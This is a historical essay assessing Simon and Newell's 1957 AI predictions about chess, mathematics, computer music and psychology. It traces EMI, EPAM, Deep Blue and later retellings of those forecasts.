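A quartet played the first three movements in public on 9 August 1956. Newspapers around the country carried a story about the concert, and the *Washington Post* ran an article headed "'Brain' Makes like Bach for Scientists". Hiller and Isaacson attributed the attention to novelty. Funk (2018), in *A Musical Suite Composed by an Electronic Brain*, writes that the suite's reception anticipated Hiller's "embattled career as an experimental composer". She admires the suite above all as conceptual performance art, so her praise is mainly for the idea of the piece, and it came half a century after the deadline.

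### David Cope's new Mozart

The next programs to get much attention from critics were by David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In 1981 he was stuck on an opera commission, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *David Howell Cope*. He started writing a program that would compose in his own style, so that he could react against its suggestions. It became Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. Cope says in Garcia's *Algorithmic Music* (2015) that the opera took eight years from commission to premiere, but only about two days once the program worked.

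Cope found his own style too hard to define, so he turned to dead composers. Cope (1999) explains in *Facing the Music* that EMI analysed a collection of a composer's pieces, worked out rules from them and used the rules to write new pieces. It also looked for and reused what he called signatures, short patterns that recur across a composer's works. Hiller and Isaacson had to write out the rules of a style by hand, whereas EMI took most of them from examples.

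One record company told Cope that the music was not contemporary, and another told him it was not classical. When he finally released an album, *Bach by Design*, he used a piano that plays itself. The first three reviews were negative, and to his annoyance they were mostly about the stiff playing. But when people performed EMI's music, the critic Stephen Smoliar suggested that the performers deserved the credit. In 1989 a local reviewer dismissed a concert two weeks before it took place, without having heard any of the program's music.

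Cope had good reason to complain about all this, but he chose which critics to answer, and some had listened carefully. Smoliar conceded in *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?* that EMI's Mozart was convincing at first hearing. Jim Aiken, whom Cope quotes, heard Mozart's turns of phrase and cadences in the right places, and concluded that "it was bad Mozart". Aiken also said that no program could ever write good Mozart, which doesn't follow from one tape. But his unfavourable verdict on the tape itself is the type of judgement the prediction was about.

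Human musicians played on the next album, which got better reviews, according to Garcia. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was "baffled and troubled" that such a program could move him, and took some comfort in its having no style of its own. A critic in The Independent questioned manufacturing new works by Mozart when most listeners already had enough real ones for a lifetime, an objection that would apply however good the imitations were.

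Cope's albums of the 1990s probably fulfilled the music prediction, some thirty years late, if a few favourable reviews are enough, but they did not if critics in general have to agree.

### Listening tests

Another kind of evidence people often cite for Cope's program, EMI, is that listeners could not tell its music from the composers' own. At an AI conference in 1992, some 2,000 visitors compared Mozart with EMI's imitations. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meeting 24, Discussion*, Cope said the test had "absolutely no scientific value", though he thought it showed that the music had some validity as style.

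The best-known test took place at the University of Oregon in 1997. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by EMI and one by her husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience decided that EMI's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's. But an audience guessing at random would have picked EMI's piece as the Bach one time in three.

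Hofstadter ran a similar test at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, where he played experts one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. In Outlook India's *Sounds Like Bach*, he recalls that nearly all the composition and theory teachers took EMI's piece for the Chopin. They were better judges than the Oregon audience, but they heard only one pair of pieces, and their votes were not independent because they voted in the same room.

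A more basic problem is that fooling listeners doesn't show that music is good. The MIT notes describe a test in which five musically sophisticated adults tried to tell recordings of free jazz from recordings of children aged two to nine playing instruments they had never learned. The adults were right in five trials out of eight. That doesn't show that the children were as musically gifted as Ornette Coleman, one of the musicians on the recordings.

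The problem remains even though services such as Suno can now turn a written description into a complete song with vocals. In November 2025 the streaming company Deezer published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, who heard two AI-generated songs and one by humans. It reported that 97 per cent failed to tell which songs were AI-generated. Someone who labelled each song by tossing a coin would get all three right one time in eight, so the 3 per cent success rate is worse than guessing. Either many people declined to guess, or they shared wrong ideas about what AI music sounds like.

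An experiment at the Missouri University of Science and Technology supports the second explanation. Listeners guessed whether a person or an AI had composed excerpts of electronic and classical music, all of which were by people. The UCSD Guardian's *Can you tell AI music from human music* (2026) reports that listeners attributed the electronic pieces to AI more often because they expected AI music to be repetitive. Researchers do not have a much better way of comparing the systems themselves. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) describes their methods as too inconsistent for that.

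Also in November 2025, "Walk My Walk", a song credited to an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s chart of country song downloads. Few people still pay to download songs, so a small number of buyers can put one at the top. Even a much bigger hit would show only that the public liked the song, and critics have disliked many popular songs.

AI can therefore now write music that people buy and that most of them cannot identify as AI-made, which is a good deal more than the *Illiac Suite* achieved. Read strictly, though, Simon's prediction requires acceptance by critics, and no event comparable to the chess match against Kasparov marks a date when that happened.

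### A theory that has to run

The psychology prediction was about theories in the form of programs. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell explain the advantage of that form by comparing thought to a conjuring trick. A psychologist can say that insight "emerges" without explaining anything, just as a spectator can say that a rabbit "materialized". A programmer can't leave the process unexplained, because a program "containing magical instructions does not run".

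A working program might still be an inaccurate model of human thinking. Simon and Newell would write a program to solve some type of problem, record people solving the same problems, and change the program to reduce any differences they found. They admitted that there had been only "slender evidence" that the Logic Theorist matched human processes.

Their next program, the General Problem Solver, gave them a closer comparison. When a rule that would bring it nearer the goal did not fit, the program made it a new goal to change the formula until it did. In the comparison that Dreyfus criticised, the task was to turn

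(R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q)

into ~(~Q · P), where the dot means "and". The program and the person, who was thinking aloud, both went roughly as follows:

1. The goal has no R, so try the rule that keeps one half of an "and" and drops the other. This would also lose P or Q, which the goal needs, so give it up.
2. Try another rule, which turns (A ∨ B) · (A ∨ C) into A ∨ (B · C). This would bring the two Rs together. But it needs "or"s, and the formula has "implies".
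3. Replace each "implies" by its definition, which gives (~R ∨ ~P) · (R ∨ Q).
4. The rule still doesn't fit, because one half has ~R and the other has R. Try to change the R to ~R.
5. This means going back to ~R ⊃ Q, which has an "implies" again, so the rule is blocked.

The resemblance is striking, since the program and the person both followed the same unsuccessful approach. A correct solution keeps both halves, rewrites the first as P ⊃ ~R, and combines it with the second to get P ⊃ Q, which is equivalent to the goal. The program and the person differed mainly between steps 4 and 5, where the person had second thoughts, noted by Dreyfus, about changing only the left half.

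Still, this comparison covered one person working on part of one problem. The program's main technique had also come from a record of this kind, so some agreement was to be expected. A program that its designers keep adjusting to fit the records needs to be tested on new people and new problems.

### EPAM and forgetting

EPAM, short for Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer, was a theory of how people memorize. Edward Feigenbaum wrote it while he was Simon's student. It simulated a standard experiment in which people learn pairs of nonsense syllables and have to give the second syllable when they see the first.

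EPAM stored syllables in a branching series of tests, and added a test only when it confused two syllables. Suppose it has learned two answers, DAX and JIR. The first letter is enough to separate them, so for the pair whose answer is JIR it stores only the cue "J". Later it is given a pair whose answer is JUK. It now has to test the last letter as well, and the old cue "J" no longer leads to a single answer, so the program may give JUK where it used to give JIR. When it detects the error, it stores a fuller cue, J–R, and gets the pair right again.

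Psychologists had often seen people do this, giving a correct answer, then a wrong one, then the correct one again. When EPAM gives the wrong answer, JIR is still stored, but the program fails to find it. This was a new explanation, which did not require the memory to fade, and it came from a mechanism that Feigenbaum had built for telling syllables apart.

EPAM also worked on one thing at a time, so the amount it learned was roughly proportional to the time it had. If a pair takes 30 seconds to learn, it should need about 15 showings of two seconds, or seven or eight of four seconds. Experiments with people found something close to this. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon as saying that because computers do one thing at a time, "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings".

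### Three weeks in Santa Monica

Simon and Newell also encouraged psychologists to adopt their methods. In October 1957, a month before the talk, the Social Science Research Council set up a committee on simulating thought, with Simon as a member. The following summer he and Newell ran a three-week course at RAND for 17 psychologists and three sociologists.

The participants insisted on writing their own programs and running them on JOHNNIAC. Newell and Simon recall in *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* that the staff privately thought this unrealistic, because graduate students needed about a semester to learn as much. About a third of the group was still working at 1 a.m. one night in the last week. Ward Edwards and Edmund Klemmer finished first, with a program that imitated how a person guesses which of two events will come next. Another team's program produced a grammatical English sentence.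 Other programs, including one called the "Belief Dilemma Resolver", simulated how people deal with conflicting beliefs.

Newell and Simon reported general agreement that programming languages were natural languages for psychological theories, but those who agreed had competed for a place on the course. In the Social Science Research Council's *Simulating Cognition*, the historian Hunter Heyck followed their later careers and found that roughly half largely continued their earlier work. Nearly half, counting the staff, noticeably changed their topics or methods.

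Simon had less success at Carnegie, his own university. From about 1961 he, Newell and Bert Green, who had been on the course, had government money for computer simulation in the psychology department. They told younger colleagues that simulation was the wave of the future. Most "did not become believers", Simon wrote to Gigerenzer and Goldstein. They resented the pressure and remained behaviourists as far as they could, studying what people do and distrusting talk of processes in the mind. Simon estimated that the number of researchers at the university using the new approach "probably doubled or tripled" between about 1973 and 1979.

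### Did psychologists need their own computers?

Gigerenzer and Goldstein think that psychologists accepted the computer as a theory of mind only after they had become used to it as a tool. Before that, computers mostly frustrated them. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which George Miller had helped to found, seemed an ideal place for simulation. In 1965–66 its computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, but debugging and maintenance took up 56 of them. As late as 1969 the center had done no simulations of thinking. Psychologists came to accept the theory after personal computers arrived in their laboratories in the late 1970s.

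Simon found this convincing and had earlier given a similar explanation himself, but the dates fit only partly. The Apple II went on sale in 1977, about four years after the growth Simon described had begun. Personal computers may well have helped the new approach spread, but they can't have started it.

Heyck's figures allow a rough check. He sampled the leading journals of several social sciences and counted the articles that used modelling of any kind, including models made only of equations. In *Psychological Review*, psychology's main journal for theory, the share went like this:

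| Period | Articles that used modelling |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 18% |
| About 1970 | 31% |
| 1980s | about two-thirds |

By about 1970, modelling appeared in over 60 per cent of articles in the leading journals of economics, political science, sociology and anthropology. Those fields reached that level without needing personal computers. But many of their models were equations that a researcher could work out on paper, so this is weaker evidence about programs.

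### What the last clause lets in

The same figures give an upper limit for the psychology prediction. If the share rose steadily during the 1960s, it was about 27 per cent in 1967. Some of those models were equations rather than programs, so well under a third of the articles could have contained a theory written as a program. The figures count articles, not theories, and cover only one journal, but a journal devoted to theory should have been one of the most likely places to find programs. If only programs count, the prediction clearly failed by the deadline.

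Simon had also allowed "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". This clause could cover many theories that nobody ever programmed. Suppose a psychologist writes that people search memory one item at a time, and so take longer when there are more items. She has described how a certain type of program would behave, even if she never writes one. If she says only that people "process information", she has used a phrase from computing but said almost nothing about any program.

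By the deadline, psychologists were using the language of computer programs more and more. Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology*, which gave the new field its name, came out in 1967. Neisser compared the psychologist's task to finding out how someone had programmed a computer, although he thought existing simulations fell far short of human thought. On a generous reading, his book supports Simon's prediction about psychology.

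Nobody seems to have counted how many theories would fit the clause. If talk of storage, retrieval and search is enough, most theories of memory, attention and problem solving would probably qualify by the late 1970s. Theories of personality, emotion and mental illness mostly would not, and Simon's prediction was about psychology as a whole. By 1970 he and Newell were writing that their approach had joined "the mainstream of scientific inquiry in experimental psychology". Their claim was reasonable, but an approach can join the mainstream without supplying most of its theories.

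Newell was less satisfied than Simon. In a 1973 paper that Gigerenzer and Goldstein discuss, he complained that psychologists still explained their findings mainly through pairs of opposites, such as nature and nurture or conscious and unconscious, and that matters only became "muddier and muddier". His complaint suggests that most theories in psychology had not yet become programs. His remedy was to put as much of psychology as possible into one program. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, trace this work from the Logic Theorist to Soar, the system he was developing as a unified theory of cognition at the end of his life.

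In 2025 researchers produced Centaur, which covers even more experiments, though in a very different way. It is a language model that they trained further on the records of 160 psychological experiments, in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data more accurately than psychologists' specialised models did.

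Centaur does what Edwards and Klemmer's program did in 1958, on a far larger scale. It is certainly a program, but less clearly a theory. Simon and Newell wrote that we do not understand the conjuror's trick merely because we can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat. They wanted a program to reach its answers by the same steps as a person, and Centaur's accuracy does not show that it works this way.

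## How Simon and Newell later judged their predictions

Simon was still defending the predictions more than forty years later. When Rapaport asked him in September 1998 where he had published the one about chess, Simon emailed him the reference and said he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that, "placed in the equivalent position today", he would make them again "for the same reasons", and added in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn." This reads like a joke at his own expense, though he may have had his critics in mind too.

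Simon based his 1957 predictions on the programs that already existed and the speed of research. A reasonable forecast can fail, so the late result doesn't prove that his reasons were bad. But by 1998 he knew that this reasoning had given a chess date about thirty years too early. Someone in an equivalent position who knew that should at least have allowed more time.

The email doesn't explain what made the predictions successful. Simon had given explanations before, first to the writer Pamela McCorduck. According to SNAC's archive record *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-*, she interviewed 36 AI researchers in 1974 and 1975, including Simon and Newell. In her memoir *This Could Be Important* (2019), McCorduck recalls that Simon explained, "not entirely convincingly", why the predictions had not come true. This is a fairly damning comment from a close friend who drank sherry with him almost every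 week. She suspected that competitiveness had driven him to make such far-fetched claims.

Newell's opinion is much harder to find. He died in 1992, five years before Deep Blue's victory, and writers on the predictions usually quote only Simon. Norberg (1991), in *Allen Newell Interview*, questioned him over three days, mostly about the funding of computer research and the growth of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Newell probably came closest to a verdict in 1973, when he complained about the state of psychological theory. The complaint suggests that he was less ready than Simon to count their prediction about psychology as a success. McCorduck describes Newell as characteristically audacious, so there is no reason to think he merely went along with Simon's boldness.

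### Three successes out of four

Simon gave his fullest defence in an interview with Doug Stewart, published in the magazine *Omni* in June 1994. He listed the predictions and said that all but the one about chess "actually took place in the following ten years". He seems to have been speaking from memory, and his list differed from the original.

| | 1957 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | world champion, unless the rules bar computers | world champion |
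| Theorem | discover and prove an important new theorem | prove a significant theorem |
| Music | critics accept that it has considerable aesthetic value | music "of aesthetic interest" |
| Psychology | most theories are programs, or qualitative statements about programs | most theories are programs |

The changes to the theorem and music predictions make them easier to fulfil. The change to the psychology prediction makes it harder, because Simon left out the clause that would have helped him most. This omission suggests an imperfect memory more than an attempt to improve his score. He conceded that one could "quibble" about the word "most", but pointed out that the General Problem Solver and several other programs were widely accepted as theories. However, "most" was the main condition, and a few accepted programs don't meet it.

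For the theorem he gave no example, and it is hard to think of one from before November 1967 that mathematicians would call significant.

Simon did give evidence about the music. He had played records of the *Illiac Suite* and the later *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians, who found the music "aesthetically interesting". He hadn't told them what they were hearing, which made the test fairer. When Stewart suggested that such verdicts were subjective, Simon asked, "So what's subjective?" He had a point, because anyone can check whether critics approve of a piece, even if their taste is subjective.

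Simon had used the same words, "aesthetically interesting," in the 1957 talk to describe a competent judge's opinion of the Illinois computer's music. If that were enough, the prediction would have come true before he made it. He had set a higher standard for the next ten years, and a private test on musicians he had picked himself doesn't show that critics thought the music met it.

Simon's favourite example of discovery by computer was BACON, a program he worked on in the 1970s. It looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried multiplying them. Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. Measured in the Earth's distance and the Earth's year, D and P are 1 and 1 for the Earth, 5.20 and 11.86 for Jupiter,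 and 9.54 and 29.46 for Saturn. As Simon described it to Stewart, BACON found the law like this:

1. P rises with D, so try P/D. This gives 1, 2.28 and 3.09, which is not constant.
2. Divide by D again. P/D² is 1, 0.44 and 0.32, which is not constant either.
3. The first ratio rises while the second falls, so multiply them. P²/D³ is 1.00 for all three planets.

Staples (1983), in *Computer intelligence*, reports Simon's account that BACON took about 59 seconds to find a law that had taken Kepler ten years. The result supports Simon's view that discovery is a selective search, although people had already chosen the two columns of numbers BACON used. It can't support his claim about the theorem prediction, because BACON came after the deadline and found laws in data, not mathematical proofs.

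### A factor of four

Simon partly conceded the chess prediction. He told Stewart that he had been "off by a factor of four" and that a computer champion would take 40 years instead of ten. This was in effect a new forecast, for 1997, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May of that year. The new forecast was much easier to make than the first, since by 1994 anyone could extend the trend in the programs' ratings.

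Gobet, a psychologist who had worked with Simon, reports in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon* (2001) that Simon was pleased in 1997 because he felt the match between Deep Blue and Kasparov had vindicated him. Simon was quick to point out that the error in the date was a rather small factor.

Whether the error was small depends on what the forecast was for. The talk's audience advised managers, and a manager who expected a machine with a champion's judgement in 1967 would have waited thirty years longer than planned. Simon could have given a range of dates from the start, as I. J. Good did in 1959. Allowing a factor of four each way, "within ten years" becomes a range from 1960 to 1997, just wide enough for chess but nearly useless to a manager. It would also have been too narrow for the theorem prediction, which on the strict reading took 69 years to come true, about seven times as long as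 forecast.

The claim that Simon was right about the direction is stronger. In 1957 it was an open question whether a digital computer could ever beat the best human chess player, and Simon was right that one could. This is a good answer to Dreyfus, who thought such machines could handle games like chess only to a small extent, but not to someone who expected a computer to win eventually and doubted only the ten-year deadline, as Shannon might have.

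### Too little effort, or machines too slow

Simon also had what he called an alibi for the chess date. He had expected excitement about the field to bring "a huge increase in effort on computer chess", which did not happen. The talk had relied on the existing pace of research and had not mentioned this condition, so the alibi adds an assumption that his audience could not have questioned.

Few people worked on chess, and Simon's own group was not trying to build a champion. He told Stewart that they were exploring how people played. Gladwin (1992), in a review of Simon's autobiography, *Models of My Life*, also finds that the aim was to simulate human problem solving, and not just to show "how computers could solve hard problems". In the 1960s Simon and his student George Baylor wrote MATER, a program that looked for forced checkmates. It followed up only powerful moves and never examined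 more than 100 possibilities, yet it found most of the famous combinations in chess books, some of them about eight moves deep. This was a success for Simon's theory, but MATER could only finish off a beaten opponent, which was not enough to win a championship. Even Baylor then left chess to study mental imagery. In the Chessprogramming wiki he recalls knowing that Simon would have preferred him to stay, since Simon was "stuck with his prediction".

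More effort would probably not have produced a computer chess champion by 1967. Even a modern program running on that year's fastest computer would have had trouble beating Petrosian.

People also quote Simon as saying "I was a little too far-sighted with chess" and that there was "no way to do it" on computers as slow as those of the time. Both quotations come from *Dinner with Simon*, an imaginary conversation that *Astrobiology Magazine* published in June 2003, more than two years after his death. The editors wrote the questions and took the answers from things he had written or said elsewhere. For instance, his answer about his father's career comes from his short Nobel Foundation autobiography. The magazine gave no source for the chess remark, so its exact wording and the question he was answering are uncertain.

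Better evidence that he thought something similar comes from a talk to Carnegie-Mellon alumni, which Staples reported in 1983. He said that "only within the last five or ten years" had computing power become cheap and strong enough to make many AI methods cost-effective. However, he was speaking of AI in general, and about cost.

If slow machines were the obstacle, Simon could have seen it in 1957, when it was already easy to work out how fast the possible chess positions multiply. His own group soon had practical evidence too, because the program he wrote with Newell and Shaw took more than an hour to choose each move, according to Dr. Dobb's. To match Deep Blue's average of three minutes a move, the program would have needed a computer over twenty times as fast, and that speed would only have let it finish on time, not play better.

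The excuse that computers were too slow also fits badly with the theory behind the prediction. Simon had argued that good heuristics make enormous searches unnecessary, and he often pointed out that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities. A program with a grandmaster's heuristics should therefore have succeeded on a slow machine. And if the computers of the time really were too slow, more chess programmers could not have made the prediction come true, so the lack of effort hardly matters. The two excuses are compatible only if the extra effort would have gone into building much faster machines.

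Simon's later research suggests a better explanation than either. He and William Chase gave chess players a memory test like de Groot's. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, a grandmaster placed 24 or 25 pieces correctly and a weekend player six or seven. When the same pieces were placed at random, the grandmaster did barely better than the weekend player. The grandmaster's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar patterns, which Simon thought took about ten years to learn. Nobody in 1957 knew how to get a program to learn them. Berliner thought there was "really no hope" of a program that played in the human style until researchers had neural networks that could learn.

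### What made Deep Blue better

Three months after Deep Blue's victory, Simon and Munakata argued that knowledge mattered more than speed. The doubling of the machine's speed between the matches had added only a fraction of a ply to its search. Yet the grandmasters who watched, and Kasparov himself, noticed a change in the quality of its play. It now seemed to play differently in different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement must have come from chess knowledge, in three forms:

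- a library of openings, probably with tens of thousands of lines of play
- better scoring of the positions at the end of each search
- an ability to recognise the type of position and change the scoring to suit it, so that a bishop might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another

They thought the last was perhaps the most important. They also suggested that the machine might have used its extra speed to recognise more complicated patterns instead of searching deeper.

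The arithmetic about speed is sound, and the IBM team members who spoke about the match also credited new chess knowledge. But IBM said little about how the machine chose its moves, so Simon and Munakata had to infer much of the rest, and they hedged with "probably" and "seems". They also had only six games to go on, and Seirawan, who wrote the other half of the same article, credited the machine's win to "brute calculating ability".

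A more serious limitation is that the argument concerns only one year's improvement. By the IBM team's rule of thumb for speed, knowledge accounts for at most 120 of the roughly 180 rating points gained between the matches. The same rule makes Deep Blue's speed advantage over Bernstein's program worth about 1,500 points. The rule is unreliable over such a long range, but the gap is large enough to show how much speed mattered over the longer period. Knowledge may well have turned a narrow loss into a narrow win, but Deep Blue would not have been strong enough to compete without its speed.

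This removes the direct contradiction between blaming slow machines for the forty years it took and crediting knowledge for the progress in the last year. It doesn't justify the 1957 reasoning that a champion would come from selective search. Simon seems to have felt this, as Gobet reports that he was pleased in 1997 but also disappointed because the winning method relied essentially on brute force.

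Simon and Munakata then predicted that, given enough knowledge, recognising cues would "gradually replace speed and brute-force search" as the main tool of powerful systems. They added that people could not program all the necessary patterns by hand, so machines would have to learn them. One year's progress in one chess machine was weak evidence for this, but they were largely right. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, a neural network that had learned chess by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. It still examined tens of thousands each second, far more than any human player.

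### Predictions as goals

When Berliner discussed the chess prediction with Simon in later years, Simon gave a different justification. He always said that such predictions were important for science because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals", and mentioned Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. Berliner thought making the prediction was "not a very scientific thing to do" when the program had never played a tournament game, and remarked that Simon "always liked being there first".

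Simon did think that people who look at the future should also try to shape it. *A quote from Herb Simon* (Farber, 2003) passes on an undated remark of his that we must look ahead at new technology "not just as forecasters but as actors". But a goal doesn't need a date, and Leonardo gave none for his flying machines. If Simon chose ten years to inspire people, we can infer little from the figure about when he expected a champion, and he could not claim credit for it as a forecast. The talk presented it as a forecast, with reasons, and the 1998 email praised it as "futurology".

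There is also little sign that the prediction inspired much work on chess. Simon said in 1994 that the increase in effort he had hoped for never came. Berliner, who went on to build one of the strongest chess machines of the 1980s, had laughed at the prediction. He credited Greenblatt's program with encouraging him to write his own. He met Simon at a conference in 1967, and when Simon heard that he was thinking of leaving IBM, Simon suggested a visit to Carnegie Mellon. Berliner enrolled there in 1969 and wrote a thesis on computer chess, guided mainly by Newell.

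## How the predictions became a cautionary tale, and how retellings changed them

Dreyfus probably did more than anyone else to make the four predictions famous, and he also changed them. He printed all four in full in his 1965 paper. In his 1972 book, he wrote that Simon had predicted, "among other things", a chess champion, an important theorem and a psychology written as programs, but he left out the prediction about music. He also cut music from the 1958 restatement, which in the earlier paper had a computer proving a theorem and composing aesthetically significant music. The book ends that sentence after the theorem, without an ellipsis.

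He gave no reason. The words "among other things" at least show that the first list is incomplete, but the second quotation has no sign that anything is missing.

In the book, Dreyfus also added that Simon had made the predictions as the General Problem Solver "seemed to be opening up the era of artificial intelligence". By the book's own chronology, that program solved its puzzle about missionaries and cannibals in about 1959, two years after the Logic Theorist's proofs. In the talk, Simon had described the Logic Theorist more fully than any other program.

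Dreyfus drew a lesson about scientists' public claims. He tested only the chess and theorem predictions, and concluded that AI was "a promise and not an accomplished fact". He tied this to the linguist Noam Chomsky's wider complaint that behavioural scientists extrapolate from a "thimbleful of knowledge" when they should tell the public how little they have established.

### A young field and its enthusiasts

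Historians of AI told a gentler story, in which the researchers learned the lesson themselves. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, compared several histories and found broad agreement that most researchers had recognised the difficulty of their task by the early to mid-1970s. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history describes older researchers warning younger ones against overclaiming when the field revived in the 1980s. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers 1952 to 1969 under the heading "Early enthusiasm, great expectations" and 1966 to 1973 under "A dose of reality".

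In 1983 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books. The book, by Simon's former student Feigenbaum and Simon's friend McCorduck, was about Japan's plan for intelligent computers. To show how computer enthusiasts had boasted before, Weizenbaum quoted Simon and Newell on machines "that think, that learn and that create". He argued that, if one believed Simon and Newell, the Japanese goals had been nearly within reach a quarter of a century earlier. He concluded that readers should distrust the language of people promoting a technology.

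Weizenbaum didn't mention the four predictions, although their deadlines had all passed sixteen years before. He relied on the claim that had no deadline, and slightly misquoted it by changing Simon's "in a visible future" to "in the visible future", which makes the period sound a little more definite.

### The press and Deep Blue

Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, brought the chess prediction back into the newspapers. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story that ran in the Spokesman-Review after Kasparov had won, said that Simon had expected a computer champion within a decade and added, "He proved to be wrong." It did not mention the other predictions.

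Simon told the reporter that he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would let computers match people. This was franker than his alibi about too little effort, because he admitted a mistake in his theory. But the story was mostly about whether Deep Blue could think. Simon said it could, while the philosopher John Searle said "Baloney" and called chess a mathematically trivial game.

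After Deep Blue won in May 1997, the pessimists had to explain themselves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that sceptics would now start "moving the goal posts", and that thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus, who was on the same programme, denied it and said he had always held that a computer could "in principle" play at world champion level. That was about half right, because in 1965 he had called his objection to computer chess a practical one but had also expected digital computers to make little progress in such games.

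McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted to the opposite of Simon's mistake. After the 1996 match, he had told his AI students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans, but it took fifteen months.

That October, Sullivan posted all four predictions to an online discussion list because its members were making so many forecasts. He had copied the predictions and their conditions from teaching notes that the AI researcher Alan Bundy had put on the web. His was one of the few retellings to consider each prediction separately. He thought the chess prediction had arguably come true and the theorem prediction had partly come true. He asked whether anyone knew of an example that fulfilled the music prediction, and he found the psychology prediction hard to assess.

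### Lessons for planners and lists of failures

Later writers mostly returned to the lesson about optimism, but for different purposes. In *The Machine Age*, Norvig (2011) compared the chess prediction with President Kennedy's promise of a moon landing and President Nixon's war on cancer, and asked how these "bold efforts" had fared. The comparison makes Simon's prediction seem more important, since he had no national programme behind him, but it also presents his forecast as a pledge.

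In 2019 Acquisition Talk, a blog on military procurement, drew the lesson that optimism can motivate people to take on big problems, but that it is dangerous for planners to lock in plans that depend on it. A year later Conversable Economist suggested that experts may get so excited about their field that they understate its difficulties. It added that overoptimism in 1957 does not prove that similar optimism today is unfounded.

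By 2026 the chess prediction regularly appeared in lists of failed forecasts. Boys Who Cried AI, a website with 37 entries, describes its purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication", which is hard to reconcile with a name taken from the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Its oldest entry, *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, quotes the chess prediction accurately, including the clause about the rules, and notes that it was one of four. But the site files it under "AGI", although Simon had not said that a chess champion would be able to do anything else.

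*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a page of teaching material, concludes that timelines are "almost always too short", often by a factor of two to ten. But it also includes Ray Kurzweil's 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which it describes as about right.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* has the clearest scoring rule, which is that a deadline was still wrong if the predicted event happened later. Its moral is that recent forecasters have rarely been wrong about the direction of progress, but have been too confident and have set deadlines that were too short. The site exists in several versions with different counting rules. One allows a single entry per forecaster, while another counts every statement and includes two by Simon among its 44. A third includes Dreyfus as an example of someone who was too pessimistic.

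Such lists also mix Simon's words, which can be checked in a journal, with much less reliable quotations. Boys Who Cried AI quotes Minsky as saying in a 1970 *Life* magazine article that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and that the article contained obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Keenable mentions Minsky's denial, but Boys Who Cried AI does not. Dreyfus had used the same article in 1972, giving the range as three to fifteen years.

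### Changes that leave the score alone

Mistakes about the occasion of the talk usually don't affect whether the predictions are judged to have come true. In the Chessprogramming wiki, Berliner places the chess prediction in a 1956 presidential address. That would bring the deadline forward to 1966, when no program was anywhere near good enough either. Berliner did remember the clause about the rules, which many people who get the date right leave out. Boys Who Cried AI counts from publication in 1958, which moves the deadline by only a few months.

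Naming the wrong program doesn't affect the score either, although it misrepresents Simon's evidence. Wikipedia's article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, in a copy from March 2026, says that Simon made the predictions "following the success" of the General Problem Solver. This is stronger than Dreyfus's wording, in which the program only seemed to open an era. The article also lists only three predictions, leaving out the one about music. Both changes evidently go back to the 1972 book, but the article also cites the 1965 paper, so a reader would not guess that the paper gives all four predictions. The article also omits the phrase "among other things".

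Small slips of this kind can show where a writer found the text. In the long extracts on Conversable Economist, Simon says "the simplest way I can summarize the situation". Dreyfus left out "the situation" in both the paper and the book. *The Optimists*, a 2026 history blog post, promises to read Simon's predictions "carefully, in their original context". But its quotation also lacks "the situation", and it puts the passage about thinking machines before the four predictions, as Dreyfus did. The quotation therefore probably came from Dreyfus, or from someone who had copied him, and not from the journal.

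### Changes that alter the score

Most of the changes that affect whether the chess prediction counts as fulfilled concern the word "champion". Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion. In the exchange preserved by Rapaport and Simon, Rapaport asked for the source in 1998 and remembered a prediction that a computer would beat the champion. On a strict reading, no computer has ever been world champion, although one beat the champion in 1997. Other writers keep the title but misdescribe the 1997 match, in which the title was not at stake. The introduction to *Dinner with Simon* says that Deep Blue won "the chess championship" from Kasparov, and Boys Who Cried AI also says that it took the world title.

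*A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short entry on encyclopedia.com, goes further and has Simon predicting that a computer would beat "a grand master". Deep Thought beat one in tournament play in November 1988, so the prediction would have been 21 years late instead of almost 30. The entry also repeats Simon's remark that he was off by a factor of four, but with its wording the factor would be about three, since 1988 was 31 years after the talk.

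*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* leaves out the clause about the rules. The omission makes no difference when judging the prediction in 1967, because the best program was far too weak for the rules to matter, but after 2006 Simon needs the clause to explain why no computer holds the title.

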